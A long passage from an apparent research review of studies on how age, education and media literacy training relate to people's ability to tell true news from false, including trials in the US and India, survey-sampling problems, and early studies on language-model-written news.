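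Finally, the volunteers had chosen to take a misinformation test, so they may have thought more than most people about how well they spot fake news. Kyrychenko and colleagues found that women judged their own ability especially accurately, while the confidence of extremely conservative volunteers had little or no relation to their scores. Because the volunteers were mostly liberal, a more typical sample might have shown a weaker link between confidence and scores. This political skew is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement, since few people in any country describe themselves as extremely conservative.

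The age patterns in the two studies also differ. In the OECD survey, people aged 18 to 24 were over 18 percentage points more confident than people aged 65 and over, although scores rose slightly with age. Among the volunteers, the youngest generation was both less confident and less accurate. Age therefore weakened the link between confidence and accuracy in the OECD survey and strengthened it among the volunteers. The effect in the OECD survey must be small. If older people scored two points higher than younger ones, the age difference in confidence would change the score gap between confident and less confident people by less than half a point.

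Neither study supports using confidence to decide who needs help. A library course for visitors who feel unsure of their ability would attract many older people and miss the confident young people, who on average did slightly worse in the OECD survey.

### Tests that resemble what they predict

A media literacy test can predict how well people judge news partly because the two tasks are almost the same. In an extreme case, a "literacy test" in which people marked headlines as true or false would predict their performance on a headline task very well, but it wouldn't explain why some people do better.

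Real tests have a milder form of this problem. The question about sunflower oil tests whether people can recognise a misleading message. Jones-Jang and colleagues' measure of information literacy covered the ability to identify reliable information and recognise statements of opinion, so it unsurprisingly predicted who recognised fake stories. Qian and colleagues' questionnaire on checking habits has the same problem where it asks people whether they often consider if a news message is accurate.

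The definition of literacy can itself include the outcome that researchers want to predict. Guess and Munger (2022), in *Digital literacy and online political behavior*, define digital literacy as the ability to judge the credibility of online information, combined with the basic skills this requires. Researchers who measured both parts would be using the ability to judge information to predict that same ability, so Guess and Munger measure only the skills.

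Overlap doesn't seem to explain the whole link between literacy and judgement. Answering Sirlin and colleagues' question about Facebook's feed requires no judgement about whether a story is true, yet people who got it right were better at telling true headlines from false ones. Qian and colleagues' digital questions, such as what spyware is, also have little to do with news. (One of them is less distinct, since it asks whether chatbots always give accurate information.)

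Scores on two tests can also correlate because some participants answer both more carefully than others. Someone who clicks at random will get about half of the true-or-false questions and half of the headlines right, and a few such people in a sample are enough to create a correlation. General knowledge and reading ability could have the same effect. Sirlin and colleagues reduced this problem by controlling for analytical thinking and news knowledge, but they did not measure reading ability.

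These studies therefore can't show how much better someone would judge news after learning what a press release is. To measure that, researchers have to teach some people and compare them with others they haven't taught.

### Whether digital literacy explains age differences

A popular explanation for why older people share more fake news is that they lack digital skills, and this is partly true. Guess and Munger surveyed 2,146 Americans who matched the national population on age, gender, ethnicity and region, and found that self-rated internet skills fell steadily with age. Among 451 people recruited through Facebook adverts, skills were about the same up to age 50 and then declined.

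But older people don't have lower literacy of every kind. In Sirlin and colleagues' survey, age had these correlations with the three measures of literacy:

| Measure | Correlation with age |
|---|---|
| Familiarity with the internet | −0.16 |
| Understanding Facebook's feed | −0.03 |
| Knowledge of how news is produced | 0.33 |

Combining these with the earlier results for accuracy gives a rough estimate that someone one standard deviation above the average age would lose about 0.04 standard deviations of discernment from being less familiar with the internet, and gain about 0.09 from knowing more about news. This assumes that the links are causal, which nobody has shown. Still, it fits the finding that older people usually judge headlines at least as well as younger people, and it means that Joan may be fairly typical.

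Two other studies that measured both age and literacy point in the same direction. Jones-Jang and colleagues found that older participants were better at identifying fake news. In *Not Who You Think*, Anspach and Carlson (2024) showed misinformation to some of the 1,079 Americans in their experiment. Young people and people with low information literacy tended to hold mistaken beliefs even without seeing the misinformation, so it changed their beliefs little. It had more effect on older people and on people with high information literacy.

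Low digital literacy could still explain why older people share more false news, even if it doesn't harm their judgement of headlines. Guess and Munger suggest that it largely accounts for the age differences in sharing found in 2016, but they did not measure sharing, so this is a hypothesis. Sirlin and colleagues found that digital literacy barely predicted which headlines people were willing to share, which is evidence against it. But their participants all used social media and took part in online surveys, so the sample probably included few people with very poor digital skills.

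Digital skill may matter more when people try to check a story, an ability that headline experiments usually don't test. Guess and Munger gave participants a search task like the one Qian and colleagues later used. In the sample recruited through Facebook, older people found fewer answers than younger people, even when both rated their own skills equally highly. The model implies that a 70-year-old would find about 0.5 fewer of the three answers than a 30-year-old.

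Among workers on Mechanical Turk, however, older people had the same self-rated internet skills as younger people and found slightly more answers. Studies that recruit there can't show whether low digital skill explains age differences, because their older participants don't have low digital skill. A better test would measure the skills of people of all ages, including some who struggle with computers, and compare the results with records of what those people share.

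## Whether teaching media literacy improves judgement

People who know more about news and the internet usually judge headlines better, but this may be because they are more curious or answer survey questions more carefully. A randomised trial can rule out such explanations. Researchers assign the lesson at random, so the two groups are alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured. If the taught group then judges news clearly better, the lesson is the likely cause.

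Without random assignment, it is harder to tell whether a course improved people's judgement. Suppose a library offers a course on false news. The people who sign up may do better than other visitors on the final test because of the course, or because they already followed the news more closely and tried harder on the test.

Researchers usually count everyone who was assigned a lesson, including those who ignored it. They therefore measure the effect of offering the lesson, which is usually smaller than its effect on people who paid attention.

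### What the trials tested

In 2017, Facebook showed users in 14 countries its "Tips to Spot False News", one of which was that shocking claims in a headline are probably false if they sound unbelievable. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess and colleagues, 2020) tested versions of these tips once in the US and twice in India. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) tested a much longer programme of classes in Bihar, India's poorest state. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* (Moore and Hancock, 2022) evaluated MediaWise for Seniors, an online course from a non-profit journalism organisation.

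| Participants | Lesson | Comparison group | Random assignment | Result soon after | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,907 American adults | Ten written tips | No tips | Yes | Discernment up 26.5% | Smaller gain after about three weeks |
| 3,273 Indian adults online | Six written tips | Placebo | Yes | Discernment up about 17% | No measurable gain after a few weeks |
| 3,744 adults in mostly rural northern India | Six tips, face to face | Placebo | Yes | No measurable gain | No measurable gain |
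| 13,592 pupils in Bihar, aged 13 to 18 | Four 90-minute classes | English classes | Yes, by village | Discernment up 0.32 standard deviations | Up 0.26 after four months |
| 381 older Americans | One-hour online course | No course | No | Accuracy up from 64% to 85% (comparison group: 55% to 57%) | Not tested |

#### Short tips

The American gain of 26.5% was small in absolute terms. On a four-point accuracy scale, people who saw no tips rated mainstream headlines about 0.55 points higher than false ones, and the tips widened that gap by 0.15 points. Only two thirds of the people assigned to see the tips could correctly answer questions about them afterwards. For those people, the tips widened the gap by an estimated 0.22 points.

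About three weeks later, the overall gain had shrunk to 0.05 points. The researchers found no clear evidence that the tips made people less willing to share false stories. Among respondents who had provided browsing records, the tips had no measurable effect on visits to false news sites.

Even shorter messages may have no effect. *Effect of Source Type and Protective Message on the Critical Evaluation* (Folkvord, Snelting and colleagues, 2022) reports a Dutch trial in which half of the 307 participants saw a ten-second warning that fake news can appear on Facebook. The warning did not significantly change how critically people said they evaluated news.

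#### Classes in Bihar

The Bihar programme lasted 14 weeks and included homework. Pupils learned how to check sources, how their own biases could mislead them and how to talk to relatives who spread false claims. The examples were about health because false health beliefs are common in Bihar. In the comparison group, 55% believed that exorcism can cure snake bites.

After the programme, pupils rated eight health stories, six of which the classes had not covered. Their gain of 0.32 standard deviations is large for this field. Four months later, a random subsample also judged political stories better, by 0.31 standard deviations, although the classes had avoided politics. This suggests that pupils had learned more than medical facts. Their parents had improved too, by 0.27 standard deviations on health stories.

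Pupils in the trial's comparison group also attended four interactive classes, so extra attention or classroom time can't explain the result. But the two programmes had different teachers, and better teaching may account for part of the gain.

Amar and colleagues think earlier trials in poorer countries failed partly because the lessons were too short. One, an hour of face-to-face training in India, had no measurable effect. The longer programme worked, but it also differed in its teachers, its content and the age of its participants, so the comparison doesn't show that it worked because it was longer.

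#### A course for older adults

The older Americans' gain of 21 percentage points is the most impressive figure in the table, but it comes from the weakest design. The 143 people who took the course had chosen to do so, while the 238 in the comparison group came from a survey company. The study also counted only people who finished the course and both surveys.

Moore and Hancock tried to make the groups more alike by showing the comparison group an advert for the course and asking who would be interested. The results were similar when they used only the 80 people who said they would be. This helps, but the groups may still have differed, because saying you are interested takes much less effort than spending an hour on a course.

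The course also changed how participants took the test, as they reported looking up 4% of the headlines before the course and 71% after it. All the headlines came from items that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined, so a search would often have led straight to the answer. The course may therefore have taught people to check headlines without making them much better at judging headlines by sight. Checking is useful, but people may do it less often when they scroll through Facebook at home.

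### Whether lessons only teach people to doubt

A lesson full of examples of false news could make people suspicious of all news, so that they reject more true stories as well as more false ones. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham raised this objection in 2023, in the earlier-mentioned re-analysis of *Bad News* and similar games, which found that the games mostly made players more doubtful. These games use psychological inoculation, which shows people weakened examples of manipulation so that they will recognise it later. Their analysis used the whole rating scale. If people rate headlines from 1 to 7, researchers can count a rating of 2 or more as "true", then 3 or more, and so on. At each cut-off, they calculate the share of true headlines accepted (the hit rate) and the share of false headlines accepted (the false-alarm rate). Plotted against each other, these rates form a curve.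 If a game only makes players more doubtful, their results move along the same curve. If it improves their discernment, the whole curve moves up, because they accept more true headlines at any given false-alarm rate.

The table shows a similar but simpler analysis of the tips trials, with mainstream headlines counted as true. Its last two columns are calculated from the published percentages. A positive bias means that participants leaned towards judging headlines false.

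| Group | Mainstream headlines rated accurate | False headlines rated accurate | Discernment (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, no tips | 57% | 32% | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| US, tips | 55% | 24% | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| US three weeks later, no tips | 59% | 33% | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| US three weeks later, tips | 57% | 29% | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| India online, no tips | 63% | 49% | 0.36 | −0.15 |
| India online, tips | 60% | 44% | 0.40 | −0.05 |

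(The article's text describes the American mainstream figures the other way round, as the share rated inaccurate, but its regression shows that belief in mainstream headlines fell.)

The objection is partly right, because the tips clearly made people more inclined to answer "false" in general, as well as better at telling true from false. In the US, the tips at first raised discernment by 0.19 and moved response bias 0.14 towards "false". Three weeks later, most of the gain in discernment had gone, while over half of the extra doubt remained. In the Indian online sample, the extra doubt was about twice as large as the gain in discernment. Small differences in the table are unreliable because the published percentages are rounded.

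Guess and colleagues (2020) report that they could no longer measure the fall in belief in mainstream news in the second American survey, but it may not have disappeared. Their estimates for false headlines (a fall of 0.08 points) and discernment (a gain of 0.05) imply that ratings of mainstream headlines were still about 0.03 points lower, compared with 0.05 at first. An effect that small is hard to detect even with thousands of people.

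#### Evidence from other lessons

Studies differ on how often teaching media literacy also makes people doubt accurate news. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* found that literacy tips made American adults more doubtful of both accurate and inaccurate news about cancer. But *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* reported a Hungarian trial in which the lesson reduced belief in false political news by 0.27 standard deviations after four weeks and left belief in real news unchanged.

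The Bihar results are also encouraging. Four months after the classes, pupils rejected false health claims more strongly than the comparison group did, by 0.33 standard deviations. Their belief in true claims was 0.06 lower, a difference that chance could explain. But some of the true claims in the first test were very easy. Even a pupil who had become too suspicious would probably still accept that smoking causes lung cancer, for example. The political stories are a better test, and belief in the true ones barely changed (−0.01).

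After the course, the older Americans were less doubtful of true headlines, and judged 88% of them correctly, up from 52%. Their accuracy on false headlines rose less, from 75% to 82%. The gain was probably larger for true headlines because a search can confirm a surprising story that a reader would otherwise reject.

The dispute over inoculation games continues. As described earlier, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation*, by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, reached the opposite conclusion to the re-analysis. One of its co-authors, Sander van der Linden, helped to create *Bad News*. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, this time with Tina Seabrooke, tested the game with Indian headlines and again found no evidence that it improved discernment.

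Both sides may be partly right, because training can have a small average benefit even if one game has none on one set of headlines. The meta-analysis combined many experiments, so it could detect a small benefit that a single experiment would miss. It also included videos and several tests, while the critics' results concern games. For now, the larger body of data favours some real improvement.

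#### How much extra doubt matters

The harm from added doubt depends on how much of the news people read is true. Moore and Hancock cite an estimate that about 99% of it is not false. Suppose someone reads 100 stories, one of them false. If the American tips affected her as they did the participants in the experiment, she would make more mistakes than before, because she would wrongly doubt two more true stories and be only 8 percentage points less likely to believe the false one.

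Guess and colleagues (2020) reach a more favourable result using records of what Americans read. They estimate that the tips would raise the share of stories people judge correctly from 62.9% to 64.6%. This is because most of the news people read comes from well-known outlets, and the tips may have slightly increased belief in those. The tips increased doubt mainly about less familiar mainstream sources. That is a smaller problem for most readers, but it could hurt a good local newspaper that few people know.

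Amar and colleagues argue that some added doubt is reasonable in India, where prominent news channels broadcast video game footage as real combat during the 2025 conflict with Pakistan. Counting mistakes also gives them all equal weight, although believing false news can do more harm than doubting true news. For example, believing that a herbal drink cures dengue fever is worse than doubting an accurate report about a film star.

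### Pooled results by age and schooling

A single trial rarely has enough people of each age and level of schooling to show who benefits most. The preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* therefore pools individual answers from many trials, with up to 30,530 participants, and separates discernment from response bias. 7,894 of them had received media literacy lessons. The data include the American and Indian tips trials, so the results don't independently confirm those trials' findings.

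In the trials that tested people before and after a media literacy lesson, those who took the lesson improved in discernment by 0.27 more than those who did not. For a typical reader, this is about four percentage points of accuracy. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from almost zero to 0.53. The benefit was about 0.07 smaller three weeks later.

The next table shows how groups differed without media literacy lessons, and how much more or less they gained from them. It uses an analysis of 12,331 people, 2,450 of whom had received the lessons.

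| Group | Difference in discernment without a lesson | Extra gain from a lesson (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Some college, compared with high school or less | 0.12 | 0.06 (−0.04 to 0.17) |
| Higher degree, compared with high school or less | 0.19 | 0.07 (−0.02 to 0.17) |
| Ages 30–49, compared with 18–29 | 0.01 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Over 50, compared with 18–29 | 0.13 | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |

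The groups that already judged news better gained at least as much from the lessons as other groups and, if anything, slightly more. In a larger analysis of 19,260 people, those with higher degrees gained an extra 0.08, with an interval that only just excludes zero. These differences are too small and uncertain to show that the lessons widen the gap between education groups, but there is no sign that the lessons narrow it.

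People over 50 gained at least about as much as people under 30, so the results give no reason to think that older people can't learn these skills. But the lessons changed older people's response bias by 0.16 more than younger people's (interval 0.07 to 0.24). If the analysis uses the textbook formula, as its other results suggest, the lessons shifted older people further towards doubting all news. Since older people already lean towards "false", a course for them should probably include plenty of surprising but true stories.

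The American tips trial suggests a possible reason why educated people might gain more. Those who could answer questions about the tips were more likely to be college graduates, and also to be older. A written list suits people used to learning from text.

The Indian trial doesn't rule out a benefit for people with little schooling. The tips improved discernment in the online sample, where 76% had degrees, but not in the rural sample, where 6% did. However, the difference between the two samples' gains was not statistically significant, and the samples also differed in other ways. Interviewers read the headlines aloud to the rural participants, only 11% of whom used WhatsApp, compared with 90% of the online participants.

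Media literacy classes in Bihar improved pupils' judgement even though most of the pupils' parents had left school early. Amar and colleagues found no consistent differences in benefit by family wealth, knowledge of science or age, although all the pupils were teenagers.

Published trials may make media literacy lessons look more effective than they are. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) note that there are few systematic studies of these lessons and that some trials that found no effect may be unpublished.

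### What a successful lesson says about group differences

Guess and colleagues (2020) conclude from their trials that poor digital media literacy is an important reason why people believe false news. The trials show that media literacy tips help, but not that a lack of media literacy caused people to believe false news. A remedy can work even if its absence didn't cause the problem, as when coffee keeps a tired driver awake.

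The same applies to differences between groups. Suppose a lesson adds five points to the scores of both graduates and non-graduates in the earlier invented example. The lesson works, but the six-point gap is unchanged, and the trial does not show what caused it. To show that a lack of skill caused the gap, researchers would need to find that non-graduates lack a particular skill, teach it to them and see them catch up.

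The pooled results don't show people with less schooling catching up with others after a media literacy lesson. This is weak evidence against the idea that a lack of skill causes the education gap, because people with less schooling may have learned less from the same lesson and so still lacked the skill.

It is also unclear whether lessons work by teaching skills. Pfänder and Altay argue that most people already have the skills to spot the kind of false news that researchers use, but may lack the motivation to apply them. Tips could work mainly by reminding people to care about accuracy. But some gains last for weeks or months, which is a long time for a reminder to have an effect.

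In the Bihar trial, pupils who had taken the classes judged news better than the comparison group. They did no better on questions about bias in the media and in their own thinking, although one class had covered that topic. A researcher who had measured only their answers to these questions would have wrongly concluded that the classes had no effect.

Testing parts of a lesson separately would help to explain how it works. In *Unbundling Digital Media Literacy Tips*, Guess, McGregor and colleagues tested tips individually because earlier experiments had tested only whole sets. Schoenberger reports in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the Bihar researchers plan to compare two ways of teaching media literacy in Brazilian public schools.

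The trials do even less to explain why older people share more false news. The trial of the course for older Americans measured how they judged headlines, not what they posted. Older people in the earlier experiments already judged headlines about as well as younger people, so a course that improves their judgement further might not change the difference in sharing.

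## How far the samples and tests represent real readers

Most of the evidence comes from people who signed up to answer online surveys, often in the United States. They judged headlines that researchers had picked, usually half of them false. Many real readers live elsewhere, see mostly true news and would never join a survey panel. These differences can make a gap between age or education groups look larger or smaller than it is in daily life.

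### Countries

The pooled analysis by Sultan and colleagues included only American participants and headlines in English. The volunteer study of MIST scores covered 24 countries, and Dolan reports that its age and education patterns generally held when the researchers excluded Americans. But many of the remaining volunteers lived in the UK, Canada or Australia, because the test existed only in English.

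Even the broadest meta-analysis, by Pfänder and Altay, drew mostly on Western participants. It covered 40 countries, but 88% of participants lived in the US or Europe, 6% in Asia and 2% in Africa. American samples were better than the others at telling true news from false, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.02 to 0.44).

In *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* (2023), Arechar, Allen and colleagues asked 8,527 social media users in countries including China, Egypt, India, Nigeria and the Philippines to rate the accuracy of ten true and ten false headlines about COVID-19. Across all the countries combined, younger people were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, and people with degrees were better. Both American patterns therefore appear in other countries, at least for COVID-19 and among social media users. In some countries,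 the respondents were more educated than the general population.

Arechar and colleagues found that the link with having a degree was about half as strong as the link with scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (0.016 compared with 0.034). In the pooled American analysis, the estimate for education was only about a tenth of the one for analytical thinking. The results probably differ partly because Arechar and colleagues did not hold analytical thinking constant when they estimated the effect of a degree. Their result therefore supports the view that adjusting for analytical thinking in the American analysis hides much of the education gap.

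The OECD's Truth Quest survey suggests that older people's advantage in judging news is unusually large in the US. In most of the 21 countries surveyed, scores rose only slightly with age. But Lesher and colleagues report that Americans aged 18 to 34 averaged 53%, the lowest score of any age group in any country, while Americans over 45 averaged 61%. Studies of Americans alone may therefore overstate the age gap in other countries. Education was a more consistent predictor, with the least educated people generally scoring lowest and the most educated highest.

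Trust in social media may explain a little of the American age gap in test scores. In the OECD's *Media consumption and privacy* (2024), Americans aged 18 to 24 were 49 percentage points more likely than those aged 65 and over to trust information on social media, compared with an average gap of 20 points across countries. People who trusted social media scored roughly 58% on the test, and those who did not scored 62%. Even if trust caused that whole difference, it would account for only about two of the eight points between younger and older Americans.

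Craig and Vijaykumar note that in the five-country survey of COVID-19 beliefs, older age was linked to lower susceptibility in every country except Mexico.

By contrast, in all 16 countries that Arechar and colleagues studied, people distinguished less between true and false headlines when saying what they would share than when rating accuracy.

Arechar and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the one proposed earlier for testing whether inattention explains why older people share more false news. Some participants rated the accuracy of a single unrelated headline before choosing what to share. This made their choices more accurate on average, but the researchers found little evidence that the benefit depended on age or any other trait they measured. If older people shared false news mainly because they forgot to think about accuracy, the reminder should have helped them more. The experiment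 measured only intentions to share COVID-19 headlines, so it is weaker evidence about political news on Facebook.

### Who answers online surveys

In the pooled American data, participants from Mechanical Turk outscored those from Lucid by 0.60 in discernment, or about ten percentage points of accuracy. Sultan and colleagues suggest that Lucid's participants may click through surveys faster, that Mechanical Turk's may have more practice with news tasks, or that the two services control quality differently.

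Sultan and colleagues' model allowed each experiment its own average, so it mainly compared older and younger people who had taken part in the same experiment. A difference between services therefore does not by itself create a false age gap, but one could arise if the older or younger volunteers within a service are unlike others their age. Older volunteers may be unusually skilled with computers, as discussed earlier, and younger ones may be unusually careless.

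Careless answering can produce an age gap even if younger and older participants judge news equally well. Suppose careful readers of every age get 75% of headlines right, while people who click at random get 50%. If 20% of the younger participants and 5% of the older ones click at random, the younger group will average 70% and the older group about 74%. If instead 20% of both groups click at random, a real gap of six points will shrink to 4.8 in the results.

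In every country Arechar and colleagues studied, participants who passed more attention checks (questions that test whether people are reading the instructions) were better at telling true headlines from false ones. Passing these checks was linked to this ability (0.040) slightly more strongly than Cognitive Reflection Test scores were, and two and a half times as strongly as having a degree was.

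Removing everyone who fails these checks could make the education gap look too small. Some people fail because they read poorly, and they probably read news poorly too. Removing them could exclude the people with little schooling who have the most trouble judging news.

Inattention may also have lowered young Americans' scores in Truth Quest, since their average of 53% is close to the 50% expected from random clicking. The researchers removed people who finished in under three minutes, but someone could pass that check after spending only about six seconds on each of the 28 claims, or less if they spent any time on the other questions. Inattention probably doesn't fully explain the low average, though. If the attentive young Americans did as well as those over 45, about 73% of the young group must have clicked at random to bring the average down to 53%.

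Lesher and colleagues defend using an online survey because they wanted to study internet users. But most internet users never join a survey panel, and those who do may differ from the rest in ways that quotas and weights don't correct. The survey's margin of error, about two percentage points for each country, accounts only for chance, not for this kind of selection.

Participants can now have a language model answer the questions for them. This can hardly have affected the pooled American analysis, because Sultan and colleagues stopped searching for studies in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The risk is greater in later surveys, especially those that pay participants. Attention checks may not help much, since a capable model can follow an instruction hidden in a long paragraph.

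Participants who answer with language models could distort group differences, depending on whom they claim to be. Once a survey has filled its other quotas, it may accept only people over 65 or people without a degree, which gives others a reason to pose as one of them. If their language models recognised the false headlines, those posing as over 65 would widen the age gap in favour of older people and those posing as non-graduates would narrow the education gap, though neither effect has been measured.

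### Which headlines people see

The same people can look skilled or unskilled depending on which claims researchers ask them to judge. Truth Quest participants recognized 71% of satirical claims as false, but only 54% of false claims made without intent to deceive. This 17-percentage-point difference is larger than any age or education gap described so far.

The choice of items also changes which group does better. Compared with people aged 18 to 24, people aged 65 and over were ten percentage points better at recognising satire as false but five points worse at recognising true claims. A test with a lot of satire would therefore favour older people, while one with a lot of true news could favour younger people. Education mattered most for disinformation (false claims spread deliberately), which people with a university-level education recognised nine points more often than people with little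 or no schooling.

Response bias also depends on which statements a test uses. Gehle, Schemer and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?*, analysed a 2022 survey in which 19,037 people in 19 countries judged ten statements about the war in Ukraine. Participants leaned strongly towards answering "false" for statements that favoured Russia (0.66 on the textbook scale, where positive values mean doubt) but hardly at all for statements that opposed it (0.04). A researcher who had used only one kind of statement would have described the same people as either very sceptical or almost neutral, depending on the kind.

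The choice of headlines may also affect ordinary headline tests, since most of the false headlines come from fact-checkers, who have reasons for choosing the claims they check. Sultan and colleagues found almost no response bias on average, but individual experiments showed a clear bias in one direction or the other, which they suggest may be partly due to the choice of headlines. Layout may also matter. In Pfänder and Altay's data, excessive doubt was greater in experiments that showed pictures with the headlines than in those that showed only text, although discernment was about the same.

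#### Showing the publisher

In American experiments, showing a headline's publisher raised discernment by 0.44, or about seven percentage points of accuracy. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.74. Republicans benefited more than Democrats.

Pfänder and Altay found no such benefit. Their estimate was −0.22 standard deviations (interval −0.47 to 0.03), so if anything, discernment was lower in studies that showed the publisher. They mostly compared different studies, which may also have differed in their headlines and participants, and the American comparison probably has the same weakness. Both results could also be right, because a publisher's name helps readers who know its reputation, and American participants may have known the outlets in their experiments better than participants elsewhere knew theirs.

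Showing the publisher might help some groups of readers more than others. Older people in Sirlin and colleagues' survey knew more about how news is produced, so hiding the publisher may take away information they use well. Sultan and colleagues compared the benefit for Republicans and Democrats but did not report it by age or education. An experiment could test this by showing the publisher to a random half of participants in each age group.

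The large international studies measured how well people judge a claim by its content. They can't show how well people judge news when they know who published it, because Arechar and colleagues gave no source information and Truth Quest labelled every claim "News".

Most headline experiments also prevent people from reading further. Truth Quest let participants click for more detail, and they did so for 29% of claims. People with a university-level education clicked 33% of the time, and people with little schooling 22%. Clicking was associated with better judgement of satire and true claims, but worse judgement of facts taken out of context, perhaps because the extra text repeated the misleading framing. Experiments that show only headlines therefore leave out a behaviour that differs between education groups.

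### How much of the news is false

A reader who thinks a story is false is much more likely to be right in an experiment than in daily life. In the pooled American experiments, participants correctly accepted 68.5% of true headlines and correctly rejected 67.2% of false ones. They therefore wrongly rejected 31.5% of the true ones. If *f* is the proportion of news that is false, the proportion of their "false" answers that are correct is:

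0.672 × *f* / (0.672 × *f* + 0.315 × (1 − *f*))

The table applies this formula to 1,000 stories.

| Proportion of news that is false | False stories rejected | True stories rejected | Rejected stories that are really false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, as in most experiments | 336 | 157 | 68% |
| One in 20 | 34 | 299 | 10% |
| One in 100 | 7 | 312 | 2% |

The reader's skill is the same in each row. When false news is rare, even a modest tendency to doubt true stories leads the reader to reject far more true stories than false ones, because true stories are so much more common.

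This changes how to judge a leaning towards "false". Readers A and B from the earlier example would both get 70% right in an ordinary experiment, although A leans towards "true" and B towards "false". If one story in 20 is false, A gets 79% right and B gets 61%. Out of 1,000 stories, B rejects ten more false ones than A, but also rejects 190 more true ones.

Real groups also differ in whether they tend to judge news true or false, so the proportion of false news affects how their accuracy compares. The next table shows accuracy for typical readers, calculated from Sultan and colleagues' estimates. The two education rows describe people who are two standard deviations apart in schooling but equal in the other traits in the model.

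| Reader | Accuracy when half the news is false | Accuracy when one story in 20 is false |
|---|---|---|
| Age 26 | 69% | 71% |
| Age 57 | 75% | 72% |
| Less schooling | 72% | 69% |
| More schooling | 73% | 74% |

An experiment with equal numbers of true and false headlines makes age look more important, and education less important, than a more realistic mix would. With the realistic mix, the age gap shrinks from six percentage points to less than one, because older readers do better only on false headlines. The education gap grows from about one point to four, because better-educated people are more willing to accept true news.

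However, the number of false stories a person believes matters as well as their accuracy. If one story in 20 were false, someone who believed everything would be right 95% of the time but would believe every false story. The 57-year-old in the table would believe about 10 of the 50 false stories in every 1,000, compared with about 17 for the 26-year-old.

These calculations also assume that people are as suspicious in daily life as in an experiment. If they relax, they will accept more stories, both true and false. If both age groups relaxed equally, older people would still lean more towards answering "false", but both groups would reject fewer true stories than the table implies. To test whether people do relax, Sultan and colleagues suggest using simulated social media sites or questioning people repeatedly during their daily lives. In such a study, researchers could vary the proportion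 of false news to see whether each age group adjusts.

### Groups and individuals

Even an accurate group average is a poor guide to any one person, because people of the same age or education differ greatly. In the study with 140 headlines, the correlation between education and discernment was 0.25, so education accounted for only about 6% (0.25 squared) of the variation in discernment between participants.

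Discernment scores also overlap a lot between age groups. The same study's results imply that individuals' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.63, while the difference between ages 26 and 57 in the pooled experiments was 0.38. If scores in both age groups follow bell curves with that spread, a randomly chosen 57-year-old would do better than a randomly chosen 26-year-old about two times in three. A library could reasonably use the averages to decide where to advertise a course, but a librarian who assumed that a particular young visitor needed it more than a particular older one would often be wrong.

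Discernment scores in the war survey varied similarly widely. Gehle and colleagues measured discernment as the chance that someone would rate a randomly chosen true statement as more likely to be true than a randomly chosen false one. The average was 0.615, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the standard deviation was 0.113. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people scored between 0.50 and 0.73, which ranges from no discernment to a fairly good level.

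People also varied in response bias. The average was 0.41 towards "false", with a standard deviation of 0.49, so about one person in five would have leaned towards "true". Sultan and colleagues' estimate for age implies a shift of only 0.19 over 31 years. Each person in the war survey judged only ten statements, so some of the spread must be measurement error, and people's real abilities and biases probably differ less than these figures suggest.

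## Whether false news written by language models is harder to judge

Readers can rarely tell whether a person or a language model wrote a piece of news. Still, in the experiments that used true and false items from both, readers told true from false at least as well when a model had written the item. These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and their results also depend on how the researchers got the model to write and which human-written news they compared it with.

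### Truth and authorship are separate questions

A veracity judgement is a judgement of whether a news item is true or false. An authorship judgement is a judgement of whether a person or a machine wrote it. All four combinations are possible, as these invented stories about a town library show:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | A reporter attends a council meeting and writes that the council voted to close the library. | A blogger makes up a story that the council has secretly sold the library to a casino. |
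| Written by a language model | A newspaper uses a model to turn the council's minutes into an accurate report of the vote. | Someone asks a model for a story about the casino bribing the mayor, and posts it as news. |

Suppose Priya works at the town hall and knows what happened. She correctly judges whether each of the four stories is true, but she can only guess who wrote them. Her colleague Tom always recognises machine writing, but he assumes that machines write falsehoods and people write the truth. He correctly identifies whether a person or a machine wrote each story, but he misjudges the truth of two of them, because he rejects the accurate machine-written report of the minutes and believes the blogger's false story.

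In many experiments, participants judge only whether a text is "real" or "fake", and "fake" could mean either false or machine-written. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, point out that a model's paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation. Their online platform, JudgeGPT, therefore has separate sliders for authorship and truth.

People's scores for judging accuracy and for identifying who wrote a text can differ greatly on the same texts. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, showed 697 people tweets about subjects such as vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth. Twitter users wrote half of the tweets, and GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, wrote the rest. Participants said whether each tweet was accurate and whether a person or an AI had written it. The last column of the table is calculated from the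 published authorship scores.

| Tweet | Truth judged correctly | Called AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| True, by a person | 72% | 33% |
| True, by GPT-3 | 84% | 34% |
| False, by a person | 92% | 40% |
| False, by GPT-3 | 89% | 40% |

Participants could usually tell whether a tweet was true, but they did no better than guessing at whether a person or an AI had written it. They called false tweets AI-written slightly more often than true ones, whoever had written them. They may have expected an AI to make things up, or noticed something odd about the false tweets and attributed it to AI.

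Participants seem to have sensed that recognising AI text was much harder than recognising disinformation. Before they learned their results, their average confidence in recognising disinformation rose from 3.05 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, while their confidence in recognising AI text fell from about 2.7 to 1.7.

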